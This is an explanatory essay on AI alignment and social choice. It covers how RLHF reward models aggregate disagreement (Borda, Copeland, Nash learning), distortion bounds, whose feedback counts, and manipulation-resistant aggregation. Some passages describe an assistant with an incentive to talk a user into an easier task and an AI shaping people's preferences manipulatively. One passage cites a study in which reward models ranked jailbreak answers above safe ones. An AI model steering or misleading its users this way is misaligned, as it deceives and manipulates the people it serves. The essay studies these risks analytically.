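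A system must also have no reason to steer what it learns. Dewey proposed a *value learner*, which starts out uncertain about what is valuable. *Value learners and wireheading* explains that it judges each possible future by the beliefs about value it would hold in that future. This is harmless if its beliefs follow evidence about a fixed fact, because it cannot expect honest evidence to push them in a direction it can predict. The danger arises when the system's own actions can decide what it will come to value.

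Suppose an assistant must do whatever task its user chooses on Friday. It can expect to earn 10 points if the user chooses tidying, but only 4 if they choose research, which is harder. On Thursday, the assistant therefore has a reason to talk up tidying. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, works out when a system has this kind of motive and describes an "indifferent" agent that does not. In this example, the designers could add 6 points whenever the user chooses research, so that the assistant expects 10 points either way. It would then have no reason to mislead the user, but also no reason to help them choose well.

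### Preferences that change for good reasons

Refusing to influence people at all would also be a mistake. A good teacher changes what students enjoy, and a doctor who explains a risk may change what a patient wants. Altman's proposal depends on such changes, since the AI would ask people to consider how their requests affect others. A system therefore needs to distinguish acceptable influence from manipulation, even though people's signals may look the same in both cases.

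Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe the problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In the usual model of reinforcement learning, one reward function scores every event. They replace it with a family of functions, R<sub>θ</sub>, in which θ stands for what the person currently cares about. The AI's actions can change θ, so the person may score the same event differently before and after the change. They show that existing training methods can reward the AI for influencing the person in questionable ways in this setting.

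For example, suppose an assistant can fill Maya's evenings for a year with either violin practice or a gambling game. She would now rate an evening of either at −1 and her usual evenings at 0. After a year of either, she would rate an evening of it at 3. Her rating would rise steadily over the year, averaging 1.

| Whose judgement counts | Violin | Gambling |
|---|---|---|
| Maya as she is now | −1, so no | −1, so no |
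| Maya on each evening as it comes | 1 on average, so yes | 1 on average, so yes |
| Maya after a year | 3, so yes | 3, so yes |
| Maya now and in a year, who must both approve | No | No |

Every rule treats the violin and the gambling alike, because the ratings are identical. Counting only her present judgement protects her from gambling but also prevents her from acquiring a taste that takes time. Counting her later judgement allows the assistant to create whatever preferences are easiest to satisfy, which is the error Hibbard admitted in 2012. Requiring both selves to approve is safest for her, but it also rules out the violin.

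Most people would say the difference lies in how the change happens and whether Maya would welcome it. She may dislike practising now but still want to become someone who loves the violin, while hoping never to become someone who loves gambling. An assistant could ask her about this before the year begins. Her answer would be a preference about her future preferences, which her nightly ratings do not contain. That answer would be useful only if the assistant had not already shaped it, for instance by describing the gambling game as a hobby people grow to love.

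## What training on pooled feedback does with disagreement

People would still want different things even if a system read everyone's signals correctly and never manipulated anyone. RLHF usually settles these disagreements through its single reward model. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) points out that this model applies an aggregation rule even when its designers mean to stay neutral.

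### The voting rule inside RLHF

Suppose an AI system is deciding whether a town should build a swimming pool, a playground or a car park on an empty plot. Fifty-five percent of residents rank the options in that order. The other 45% rank the playground first, the car park second and the pool last. The system shows residents two plans at a time, asks which they prefer, and fits a reward model to their answers with the Bradley–Terry formula.

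With enough answers, the reward model will rank the plans by *Borda score*, the chance that a randomly drawn person prefers a plan to a randomly drawn alternative. The pool wins 55% of comparisons with the playground and 55% with the car park, so it scores 0.55. The playground wins 45% against the pool and 100% against the car park, so it scores 0.725. The car park wins 45% against the pool and none against the playground, so it scores 0.225. The playground ranks first, although 55% of residents prefer the pool to it.

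Training corrects errors by adjusting each option's score. If the reward model predicts fewer wins than an option actually gets, training raises the option's score to improve the fit, and if the model predicts too many, training lowers the score. When the data are unlimited and every option can have any score, training settles only once each option's average predicted win rate equals its real one, though the individual predictions behind that average can still be wrong.

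| Comparison | Residents who prefer the first | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Pool or playground | 55% | 37% |
| Pool or car park | 55% | 73% |
| Playground or car park | 100% | 82% |

Both predictions for the pool are off by 18 points, but their average, 55%, is correct. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an option with a higher score has a better predicted chance against every opponent. If the system asks about every pair equally often, the scores must therefore rank the options in the same order as their average win rates, which are the Borda scores.

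According to Halpern and colleagues, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had the central equation by 1929, in work on tournament results. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell applied the theorem to RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), and to what they call *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects people's feedback but is not an input to the reward model. If a developer pools answers anonymously, each annotator's identity is hidden context. Lapses of attention and differences in how people read the instructions are also hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the reward model combines all of these by Borda score too.

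The last stage of RLHF can turn a modest lead in score into a model that almost always gives the leading answer. In the idealised version that Halpern and colleagues analyse, training multiplies the original model's probability of each answer by exp(k × score), where a larger k lets the trained model move further from the original. The playground scores about 0.53 more than the pool. If the original model was equally likely to propose either and k is 10, the trained model will propose the playground about 200 times as often.

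Real reward models also have to score answers that nobody has judged, so they compute every score from the same internal settings. Changing those settings to correct one score alters others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) shows that when a reward model's score is a weighted sum of fixed features, standard training can violate even a unanimous preference. As an extreme example, suppose a reward model could detect only an answer's length. If people usually preferred longer answers, it would score a long, wrong answer above a short, correct one, even if everybody preferred the short one. Modern reward models detect far more than length, so the problem is probably rarer in practice, though later work has extended the proof to richer models.

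### The playground as a compromise

There is a good case for building the playground, because it is everyone's first or second choice, while 45% of residents would rather have a car park than the pool. Suppose each resident values their favourite plan at 10 and their least favourite at 0. The pool then averages 5.5. The playground averages more, and so does more good overall, as long as the majority value it at more than about 1.8, which is only slightly above the 0 they give the car park.

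Borda scores generally reward broad acceptability. Halpern and colleagues note the usual complaint that bland answers then beat distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) treats a similar outcome as a flaw. In its example, five people name their favourite colours, and the rule picks red although three of them like blue best.

A more serious objection is that the outcome depends on the car park, which nobody ranks first. If the town drops it from the list, the pool wins by 55% to 45%. Anyone who wanted the playground could therefore propose a car park they had no wish to build. (Arrow's theorem implies that any rule for ranking three or more options will sometimes show this kind of dependence, unless it has some other serious defect.)

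The car park does add some information, however. When 45% of residents rank even a car park above the pool, they probably dislike the pool a good deal, and a simple vote between pool and playground would not show that. But how much the system learns this way depends on which other plans happen to be on the list.

### Ten swimming pools

The list matters even more when it contains near-duplicates. Suppose an architect submits ten almost identical pool designs, and residents split evenly between any two of them.

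| Plans on the list | Borda score of a pool | Borda score of the playground | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pool, playground | 0.55 | 0.45 | Pool |
| One pool, playground, car park | 0.55 | 0.725 | Playground |
| Ten pools, playground, car park | 0.51 | 0.50 | A pool |

Residents' preferences are the same in every row. The extra pools hurt the playground because most of its comparisons are now with a pool, and it loses 55% of those. Extra car parks would help the playground. With nine car parks on the list, it would beat the pool even if 90% of residents ranked the pool first and only 10% ranked the playground first and the pool last.

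Chatbot training is prone to this problem. Developers usually get the candidate answers from a language model, which tends to produce many wordings of a few ideas. How often each idea appears then depends on the model's tendencies as well as on what people want. An AGI that drew up its own plans for people to judge would influence the result in the same way, whether or not it was trying to.

Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to an answer with many others like it and more to one that stands alone, so adding another paraphrase makes little difference. Designers still have to decide what makes two answers similar. Two swimming pools that differ only in their entrance fee might look like duplicates to an architect, but not to a family that can afford only one of them.

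### Replacing a split with a majority

Many developers remove disagreement before training starts. They ask several people about each pair, take the majority's answer as the label, and discard the rest as noise. In the town, where 55% prefer the pool to the playground, the training data would look the same as if everyone did.

With this change, the reward model follows the *Copeland rule*, which ranks each option by how many others it beats in a majority vote. The pool beats both other plans and the playground beats only the car park, so the pool wins. An option that beats every other by a majority always comes first under the Copeland rule, but not always under the Borda rule. However, the Copeland rule counts a 51% majority the same as a unanimous one, and the system has no record that 45% of residents ranked the winner last.

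Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, argue that ordinary RLHF often follows majorities too. In practice, usually no more than one person judges each pair of answers. Every label is then all or nothing, as it would be after a majority vote, and the reward model gives the highest score to an option that beats all the others. Xiao and colleagues think this helps explain why RLHF works well despite its theoretical faults. However, one person's choice may not match the majority's. If the system asks a single resident to compare the pool and the playground, it has a 45% chance of recording the minority's view as the town's.

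Developers can also change the rule by changing the formula that training minimises. *Differential Voting* (2026) presents one formula that reproduces the Copeland rule and another that reproduces the Kemeny rule, which selects the ranking that contradicts the fewest of people's pairwise judgements. When people disagree, the choice between such formulas can decide who wins.

### Contests instead of scores

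Majority preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose a third of residents rank the plans pool, playground, car park, a third rank them playground, car park, pool, and a third rank them car park, pool, playground. Two-thirds then prefer the pool to the playground, two-thirds the playground to the car park, and two-thirds the car park to the pool. Giving each plan a single score cannot reproduce all three majority preferences, even though each resident's ranking is consistent. Xiao and colleagues cite a proof that such cycles become almost certain as the number of answers grows, even with only three annotators.

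*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proposes a method that doesn't use scores. The method is named after the mathematician John Nash, who studied situations in games where no player can do better by changing only their own strategy.

1. Developers train a model that takes two answers and predicts how likely a randomly chosen person is to prefer one to the other. Its predictions for different pairs do not have to fit a single ranking, so it can represent a cycle.
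2. They treat training as a game between two policies. Each policy produces an answer, and the one whose answer people prefer wins.
3. They look for a policy that no rival can beat more than half the time, usually by training a policy against versions of itself.

Such a policy always exists, because it is allowed to choose at random. For the residents who disagree in a circle, it proposes each plan a third of the time, and no other policy does better than a draw against it. In the original example it always proposes the pool, since the pool beats both other plans. Adding exact copies of an answer does not change the result, though adding near-copies can.

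Voting theorists call the underlying rule *maximal lotteries*. A lottery suits a chatbot that answers similar questions millions of times, because each group's favourite will appear quite often. It is harder to accept for a decision made once that affects everyone. The town will get only one building, and two-thirds of its residents will have preferred one of the others.

### Slight preferences and serious needs

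So far, everyone's preference has counted equally, however strongly they held it. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger of this with a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. The company asks its customers whether they want information about the Pell Grant, which is aid for students from low-income families. Most customers are well off and would rather read about something else, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less.

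Suppose 80% of customers lose one point when the chatbot mentions the grant, because it wastes a little of their time, and the other 20%, who are poorer students, gain 50 points because they can now afford college. Mentioning it is worth 9.2 points per person on average. But if everyone chooses what suits them, 80% of the comparisons favour leaving it out, and the reward model scores that option about 1.4 higher. The difference in scores would be the same if the poorer students gained only one point.

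Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always rank options by their average value to people from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They also showed that RLHF does rank options correctly when people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option. Training therefore copes well with disagreement that resembles random noise, but it can misrank options when one matters far more to some people than to others.

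Giving more weight to strong preferences has its own risks. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that serving the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and people who knew about the weighting would have a reason to exaggerate.

Their alternative is to have the reward model estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. A wide range indicates that some factor missing from the data is dividing people. The researchers tested this on a dataset from Anthropic in which annotators had judged half of the comparisons on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. A standard reward model trained on all of them ranked a harmful answer above a safe one for 25.1% of a set of *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. Harmful answers to such prompts often look very helpful, and the model had no information about which standard each annotator had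 used. When the researchers instead compared answers by the bottom end of their ranges, one version of their model ranked the harmful answer higher only 13.4% of the time, and it was nearly as good at recognising helpful answers.

That caution makes sense when the objection is that an answer is harmful. But because the researchers used the lowest 1% of each range, it could give a very small group something close to a veto across a whole population.

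### How much average benefit a method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how bad the loss can get. They assume that each option has a *utility* for each person, a number from 0 to 1 for how much they value it, and that each person chooses according to their own Bradley–Terry formula. As before, β measures how reliably people pick the option they value more. A method's *distortion* is the largest value that this ratio can take in any population:

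distortion = highest possible average utility / average utility under the method

A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that people may get only half the benefit they could have had.

As with a single person, mistakes are useful because they show how strongly people feel. Suppose the town's majority value the pool at 1 and the playground at 0.9, while the minority value the playground at 1 and the pool at 0. Let β be 4.6, so that people choose something they value at 0 over something they value at 1 only 1% of the time. Members of the majority pick the pool over the playground 61% of the time, because they hardly mind which they get. The minority pick the playground 99% of the time. Overall, the playground wins 66% of these comparisons, and both RLHF and Nash learning would choose it.

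However, we can learn only a limited amount from people's mistakes. Suppose 10% of people value one special option at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 90% value the special option at 0 and each of the others at 0.047. The minority almost always choose the special option and the majority lean very slightly against it, so every comparison comes out at about 50:50. The special option has an average utility of 0.10 and the others have about 0.043, but the pooled results don't show which option is special. If there are many options, any choice based on these results is a guess, and it will usually achieve less than half the highest possible average utility.

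Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes a single comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

(β / 2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

When β is 4.6, this is about 2.3. Nash learning achieves it exactly, given enough data. RLHF does worse, particularly when developers keep the trained model close to the original, as they usually do.

| Method | Worst case if the model can change freely, with β at 4.6 | Worst case if it must stay close to the original |
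|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| RLHF | Between 2.3 and 5.5 | Can grow exponentially with β, and has no limit for some ways of choosing pairs |

RLHF's worst results arise when people mostly judge answers that the model will rarely give. Suppose nearly every comparison is between an excellent answer and one of two ordinary ones. The reward model learns how each ordinary answer does against the excellent one, but little about how they compare with each other. A tiny group of people who love the worse ordinary answer can then give it the higher score. If the model has to stay close to an original that almost never produced the excellent answer, it must choose between the two ordinary ones, and it picks the worse one. Nash learning avoids this by looking for a policy that would not lose to any other policy the model could become.

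A follow-up paper by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, including Haghtalab, is more favorable to RLHF. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* attributes the exponential losses to this mismatch between the answers people judge and the answers the original model gives. When the two match, they find that a version of RLHF that caps extreme scores has a distortion roughly proportional to β, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. The contractors who trained InstructGPT ranked answers from the model itself, so the mismatch there was probably small. It could be much larger for a system trained on years of public reactions to older systems and to events it had nothing to do with.

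All of these figures are worst cases, and typical losses may be far smaller. Methods can also do better by giving different people different answers. If half of a chatbot's users want short replies and half want long ones, a policy that treats all users alike satisfies only half of them on average, but one that adapts to each user's preference can satisfy everybody. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the best possible guarantee to every group on a list drawn up in advance, even if the groups overlap and each user makes only one comparison. They tested the method on comparisons simulated from people's ratings of four coffees. For the group that fared worst, the distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. Personal answers remove the need to settle many disagreements, but not those about something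 everyone has to share, such as an empty plot of land.

### Whose comparisons, and how many from each person

Every guarantee so far concerns the people who give the feedback, and they may differ from the people the system affects. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that reward models trained on the pooled labels of an unrepresentative group of contractors do not give a policy that serves society's preferences. A biased sample can change the winner even if everyone answers honestly. If supporters of the pool made up 70% of those who answered instead of 55%, the pool's Borda score would be 0.70 and the playground's 0.65, and the system would build the pool.

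Pooled training also gives people influence in proportion to the number of comparisons they make, so a resident who answers 100 questions has as much influence as 100 residents who answer one each. This could matter a great deal with volunteered feedback. If Cobot had pooled its feedback in a single reward model, User M alone would have had nearly a fifth of the influence.

If each person gives only one comparison, a system cannot distinguish a town where nobody minds which plan wins from one divided evenly between two groups who care intensely, because both produce a 50:50 split. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to tell such populations apart, under certain assumptions about how preferences are structured. In the earlier example, anyone from the 10% minority would choose the special option almost every time it appeared, while everyone else would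 choose nearly at random. A developer could see this pattern only by recording which answers came from the same person, and anonymous pooling discards that record.

Signals that people do not intend as judgements may also help. Halpern and colleagues cite research on using the time people take to choose as evidence of how strongly they feel, which the choice alone does not reveal. A system would again need a feedback model to interpret this evidence, because someone who takes ten seconds to choose may be torn between two good plans or may have looked away from the screen.

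## Choosing who counts and how to combine them

Unless developers decide how to settle disagreements, the training method may settle them by accident. Seth Baum (2020), of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, groups the decisions into three kinds: *standing* (whose views count), *measurement* (how to identify those views), and *aggregation* (how to combine them). Baum argues that designers must make all three in advance, because a society has no single overall view for an AI system to find. Telling the system to work out who should count does not avoid the problem, since it would have to consult somebody first.

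### Users, neighbours, toddlers and cows

Suppose an AI system controls how much water a reservoir releases, and farmers use an app to order water from it. If only users' signals count, the system will score well by pleasing the farmers, even if the town downstream runs out of water. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) argues for counting everyone a system affects, which often means the general public. Many of these people will know little about how the system works, so advocacy groups or regulators might have to speak for some of them.

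Sensors can collect feedback from some of those who cannot vote. A toddler in the town has no opinion on water policy, but a microphone can record crying, and a collar can record a cow's heart rate. The system would still need a feedback model for each, and neither can tell it when it has guessed wrong. They also react only to what is happening now, so their signals don't show what they will need from next year's water supply. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) suggests that other people represent small children and animals. Including animals also requires deciding how much each one counts. More than 20 billion chickens are alive at any time, so they would outvote humanity if each had one vote.

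People who are not yet born emit no signals. The preferences of people alive today can partly protect them, because many people care about their grandchildren. But as *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) points out, this concern probably weakens for people further in the future. If the farmers are drawing on groundwater that takes 500 years to refill, hardly anyone whose signals the system can read will care enough to stop them.

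An AI system, or the people who control it, may also affect who exists to be counted. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum warns that someone could change a society's overall values by changing who belongs to it, through fertility policy or even genocide. Hibbard wanted to continue counting the dead because of a similar worry. *Positive Alignment* (2026) adds that AI systems may themselves come to deserve moral consideration. If they did, and each copy counted separately, whoever owned the most servers could create a majority by running more copies.

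### Who wears the sensors

Deciding to count everyone achieves little if the feedback comes mostly from some of them. *Positive Alignment* predicts that AI models will by default serve the preferences that are easiest to read or have the most economic power behind them.

Suppose a town has 600 better-off residents, 90% of whom wear a health tracker, and 400 poorer residents, 20% of whom do. The system receives 540 data streams from the first group and 80 from the second. The poorer residents make up 40% of the town but supply only 13% of the data streams.

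The usual statistical correction would count each poorer wearer as five people and each better-off wearer as about 1.1. This works if the poorer residents who own trackers resemble those who don't, but they may not. If the owners work in air-conditioned offices and the others work outdoors, the system will underestimate how much the town suffers in a heatwave, whatever weights it uses. Each faulty tracker worn by a poorer resident will also add five times as much error. If nobody in a group owns a tracker, the correction can't include that group.

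Another option is to listen carefully to a few people instead of trying to hear from everyone. Conitzer and colleagues point to methods for choosing citizens' assemblies that resemble the whole population, and to schemes in which people elect representatives or delegate their say to someone they trust. A few hundred well-chosen people with identical trackers could represent the town better than 620 volunteers.

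Bachmann and colleagues think that some groups may deserve more weight in some decisions, and that people should set those weights democratically, for instance through a council advised by experts. But somebody has to choose the council, and a designer would probably start from an existing electorate, which leaves out children and often foreigners.

### Ann's scale and Bob's

Once the designer has decided who counts, the system may need to compare how strongly those people feel. Suppose Ann gives plan A a score of 1 and plan B a score of 0, while Bob gives A a score of 0 and B a score of 0.8. Plan A has the higher total, 1 to 0.8. If all of Bob's scores are doubled, plan B wins by 1.6 to 1.

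The doubling changes none of Bob's choices. He still picks B over A and accepts the same gambles. His mistakes don't reveal how much he cares either, because people err less both when more is at stake and when they choose more carefully. If Bob picks B 88% of the time, then in the noisy-choice formula the gap between his scores multiplied by β, which measures how carefully he chooses, is 2. He may have a gap of 2 with β at 1, or feel half as strongly but choose more carefully, with β at 2. A system that compared people by their consistency would give more weight to careful people.

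One common solution is to set everyone's least favourite option at 0 and their favourite at 1. This gives people an equal say, but does not measure how much they care. In the earlier example of the college-advice chatbot, mentioning a grant takes a moment of most customers' attention and lets a minority afford college. If the only options were to mention the grant or leave it out, the rescaling would count saving a moment's attention and being able to afford college equally, at 1.

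### Whether a heartbeat could be a common unit

Sensor data might help with comparing different people's feelings, because heart rate is measured in the same unit for everyone. People also share most of their biology, and a racing heart is harder to fake than a five-star rating. People already compare feelings all the time without a theory of how to do it. For example, a parent who hears one child scream in pain and another grumble about lunch knows which to go to first.

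Problems arise when a designer has to turn a sensor reading into an amount of feeling. Suppose Ann, a trained runner, has a resting heart rate of 45, Bob has one of 75, and the same bad news raises both to 90.

| What the designer measures | Ann | Bob | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate reached | 90 | 90 | They are equally upset |
| Rise in beats per minute | 45 | 15 | Ann is three times as upset |
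| Percentage rise | 100% | 20% | Ann is five times as upset |

The readings don't show which row is right. Taking beta blockers, a common heart medicine, would make a person count for less under all three measures. A mouse, whose heart beats about 600 times a minute, would count for a lot under the first. A designer could calibrate the readings by asking Ann and Bob to rate their distress out of ten, but then the comparison would depend on whether Ann's seven means the same as Bob's, which is the original problem.

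Sensors can probably tell one person's agony from another's irritation, at least if the two are in similar health. That would settle some important cases, including many in which a majority's convenience conflicts with a minority's suffering. But a system that adds up millions of small differences would depend on finer comparisons, such as whether Bob's 0.8 ought to be 1.6, and this level of accuracy would not settle those.

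### Harsanyi's weighted sum

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that combining people's scores by adding them up follows from three conditions.

1. Each person's preferences between risky prospects obey the rules of expected utility, so that we can give every outcome a number for that person, and they prefer whichever prospect has the higher average.
2. The overall preference, which an AI system might follow, obeys the same rules.
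3. If every person is indifferent between two prospects, the overall preference is indifferent too.

The overall value of an outcome must then be a weighted sum of its value to each person, give or take a constant:

overall value = w₁ × u₁ + w₂ × u₂ + … + wₙ × uₙ + constant

Here u₁ is the outcome's value to the first person, w₁ is that person's weight, and so on. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses the theorem to justify considering only weighted sums in its search for the best overall result.

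Harsanyi's three conditions do not determine the weights, and they allow zero or negative ones. A stronger third condition, that the overall preference should favour anything that benefits someone and harms nobody, requires every weight to be positive. In the example, plan A wins if Ann's weight is more than 0.8 times Bob's. Doubling Bob's scale and halving his weight doesn't change any total, so choosing the weights and choosing the scales are the same decision. Giving everyone a weight of 1 is therefore neutral only if the scales were already comparable.

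The second condition is also open to doubt. Suppose Ann and Bob need the same donated kidney and would benefit equally. With equal weights, the sum is the same whether the system gives the kidney to Ann or tosses a coin. The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that the coin toss is fairer because it gives Bob a chance, and that a good overall preference should therefore depend on more than the average result.

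### Arrow's theorem and 23 voters

A designer who distrusts all such scales could use rankings, which contain no amounts. The result then depends heavily on the rule. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

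Under the Borda count, which gives two points for each first place and one for each second, C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant run-off removes the option with the fewest first places, which is C, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. Different majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which forms a cycle, so the rule drops the narrowest majority, A's over B, and B wins.

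Each rule has defenders, and a theorem published by Kenneth Arrow in 1951 explains why none of them is beyond criticism. If there are at least three options and a finite number of people, no rule for turning their rankings into a group ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings, and always produces a complete ranking without cycles.
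- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- Nobody is a dictator, meaning a person whose every preference becomes the group's preference whatever the others want.

According to Conitzer and colleagues, designers who want to avoid dictators and vetoes generally have to relax the third condition.

A continuous signal can avoid this impossibility, because Arrow's theorem covers only rules that use rankings alone. If people's scores are on a common scale, adding them up meets all four conditions. But Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that no rule can meet them all if the scores show how strongly each person feels relative to their own other preferences, but cannot be compared between people.

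Rescaling everyone's scores to run from 0 to 1 doesn't help, because it breaks the third condition. Ann's plan A and Bob's plan B then tie, with one point each. If someone adds a plan C that Bob likes twice as much as B and Ann likes no better than B, Bob's score for B drops to 0.5. Plan A now beats plan B, though nobody has changed their mind about either. The theorem also applies to the scores in a standard reward model, because training derives them from comparisons.

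### Two teachers and one robot

All of this assumes that people's signals are honest. In the assistance game described earlier, the person benefits from being honest because the person and the robot share a score, but this is no longer true with two people.

Suppose a robot can make 50 paperclips and 50 staples, or 90 of just one, and aims to maximize the total value to Ann and Bob. A paperclip is worth 0.6 to Ann and 0.3 to Bob, and a staple is worth 0.4 to Ann and 0.7 to Bob.

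| What the robot makes | Value to Ann | Value to Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of each | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 90 staples | 36 | 63 | 99 |
| 90 paperclips | 54 | 27 | 81 |

If both teach the robot honestly, it makes 50 of each. But if Bob behaves as though paperclips were worthless to him and each staple were worth 1, the robot will calculate that 90 staples are worth 126 in total and make those. Bob gains 13 and Ann loses 14. If Ann expects this, she can pretend to care only about paperclips, and the robot will go back to making 50 of each. The two lies happen to produce the right result, but the robot no longer has reliable information about what either of them wants.

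Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that this problem is very general. Their theorem applies to any rule that picks one winner from people's rankings, accepts every possible ranking, doesn't use chance, and can produce at least three different winners. Under any such rule, either one person always gets their favourite of the possible winners, or someone can sometimes get a result they prefer by ranking dishonestly.

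This theorem applies to continuous signals, although Arrow's does not. Gibbard's version covers any procedure that doesn't use chance, whatever people submit, and people can exaggerate more with scores than with rankings. Involuntary signals are a partial exception, because the theorem assumes that people choose what to send. Bob cannot simply decide to have a heart rate of 120, but he can run upstairs whenever the system proposes a plan he dislikes, or have someone else wear his tracker.

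People can also manipulate a system by sending extra signals or coordinating them. A company might open thousands of accounts, or connect thousands of cheap trackers to a program that simulates the heartbeats of contented people. A campaign group could tell its members which answers to rate poorly. Conitzer and colleagues mention research on *false-name-proof* rules, under which nobody gains by taking part more than once. The alternative is to check each participant's identity, but people may resist this if the system also records their pulse.

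Designers can also train a system to combine people's reports so that nobody gains by lying. During training, another program searches for lies that would benefit the person telling them, and the system receives a penalty when the program finds one. An and Du point out that a weak search will miss some, so the system may appear safe until somebody searches more thoroughly.

### A median instead of an average

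In special cases, some rules do give people no reason to lie. Conitzer and colleagues imagine three people rating a chatbot's answer out of ten, and a system that averages their ratings. Two give it 6, and the third thinks it deserves 3. An honest 3 makes the average 5, but a dishonest 0 makes it 4, closer to what the third person wants. If the system instead uses the median, the middle of the three ratings, the result is 6 either way. Nobody can move the median closer to their own view by lying.

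Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) extend this idea to RLHF in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They first show that with one existing method, which tries to maximise people's average benefit, a single dishonest participant can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. The participant can do this by exaggerating about something nobody cares about. For example, if every plan for the empty plot except the car park includes trees, someone who wants the car park could pretend to hate trees.

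They then prove that completely preventing lies can greatly reduce how much people benefit. A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can gain by misreporting what they want. In the worst case, a strategyproof rule delivers no more than 1/k of the highest possible average benefit, where k is the number of people. For 100 people, that is 1%. The proof uses a version of Gibbard's result in which a strategyproof rule must either obey one person or always choose between the same two options. Either kind of rule can be terrible for nearly everyone.

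Their own method therefore settles for making lies nearly useless:

1. From each person's comparisons, estimate how much weight they put on each feature of an answer, such as its length or politeness.
2. Work out how uncertain each estimate is.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across people, allowing for that uncertainty.
4. Choose the policy that does best if the true medians are as unfavourable to it as the uncertainty allows.

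The most that a person can gain by lying halves when each person answers four times as many questions. The loss compared with the best average result has an upper limit made up of two parts. One part shrinks as more people take part, but the other grows in proportion to their number if each person answers the same number of questions. If the number of people doubles, each has to answer four times as many questions to keep the second part constant. The true loss may be much smaller than this limit, but the guarantee is of little use for a system with millions of users who each answer a few questions.

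It also depends on strong assumptions. The features must be known in advance, and the system must be able to adjust each one independently, which is impossible when a fixed budget forces a choice between them. The proof also assumes that the median is close to the average. This assumption fails for the college grant, where the median customer loses one point but the average gain is 9.2 points.

### Drawing a person at random

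Wojtowicz and colleagues study *random dictatorship*, a rule that uses chance to make lying useless. For each question, the system draws one person at random and answers as that person would. Bob's report matters only when the system draws him, and then he wants it to answer according to his true views. The rule needs no common scale and follows each group's preferences some of the time.

Most of the paper's results require each person's *utility* to be linear, meaning that an answer's value to them is a weighted sum of its features. Developers can then train a single model to replace the random draw of a person. The model's answers vary, and their average effect on each person's welfare matches that of the draw exactly or as closely as the developers like.

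Ordinary RLHF can work much like drawing a labeller at random for each question and copying their choice. The two have the same effect on people's welfare if the trained model gives each answer about as often as the labellers would choose it, and faces the same mix of questions as in training. This is strategyproof if people always choose the option they value more. Real people are less consistent, so they can gain by exaggerating. Someone who slightly prefers short answers might honestly pick them 60% of the time, but they will have more influence if they pick them every time.

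The drawback of a random dictatorship is that it ignores how much is at stake. In the college example, it would mention the grant 20% of the time, for an average benefit of 1.84 points per customer instead of 9.2. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss has no limit in the worst case, when a few people feel very strongly about something and a large majority leans slightly the other way.

They then calculated the loss on four sets of real choices. The average majority margin in the table is the gap between the shares of people on the two sides of a question, so a margin of 0.66 means a split of 83% to 17%.

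| What people chose between | Average majority margin | Benefit lost, compared with the best total |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who need a kidney | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Chatbot answers | 0.60 | 26.0% |
| Charities that could receive surplus food | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Groups of people a car could spare in a crash | 0.41 | 41.8% |

These losses are far from the worst case, but they are substantial, and they grow as people disagree more. The samples range from 2,387 people for the chatbot answers to 19 for the food charity. Assuming that utilities are linear seems tolerable here. Curved utilities clearly predicted people's choices better only in the kidney case, and even there, treating utilities as linear lost about 1% of the possible benefit.

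A larger weakness is how the utilities are compared between people. The researchers estimated each person's utilities from that person's own choices, so the size of the estimates reflects how consistently the person chose. As with Bob's two possible gaps, someone who answered carelessly counts for less in the "best total" that the researchers measured losses against.

### The sum, the worst-off and a floor under harm

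Even if everyone is honest and uses a common scale, designers have to decide whether a large gain for some can make up for a loss to others. Suppose an AI system chooses a flight path for an airport, and the numbers measure how much better or worse off three neighbours would be than today.

| Flight path | Ann | Bob | Cara | Total | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 10 | 8 | −6 | 12 | −6 |
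| East | 6 | 4 | −1 | 9 | −1 |
| South | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

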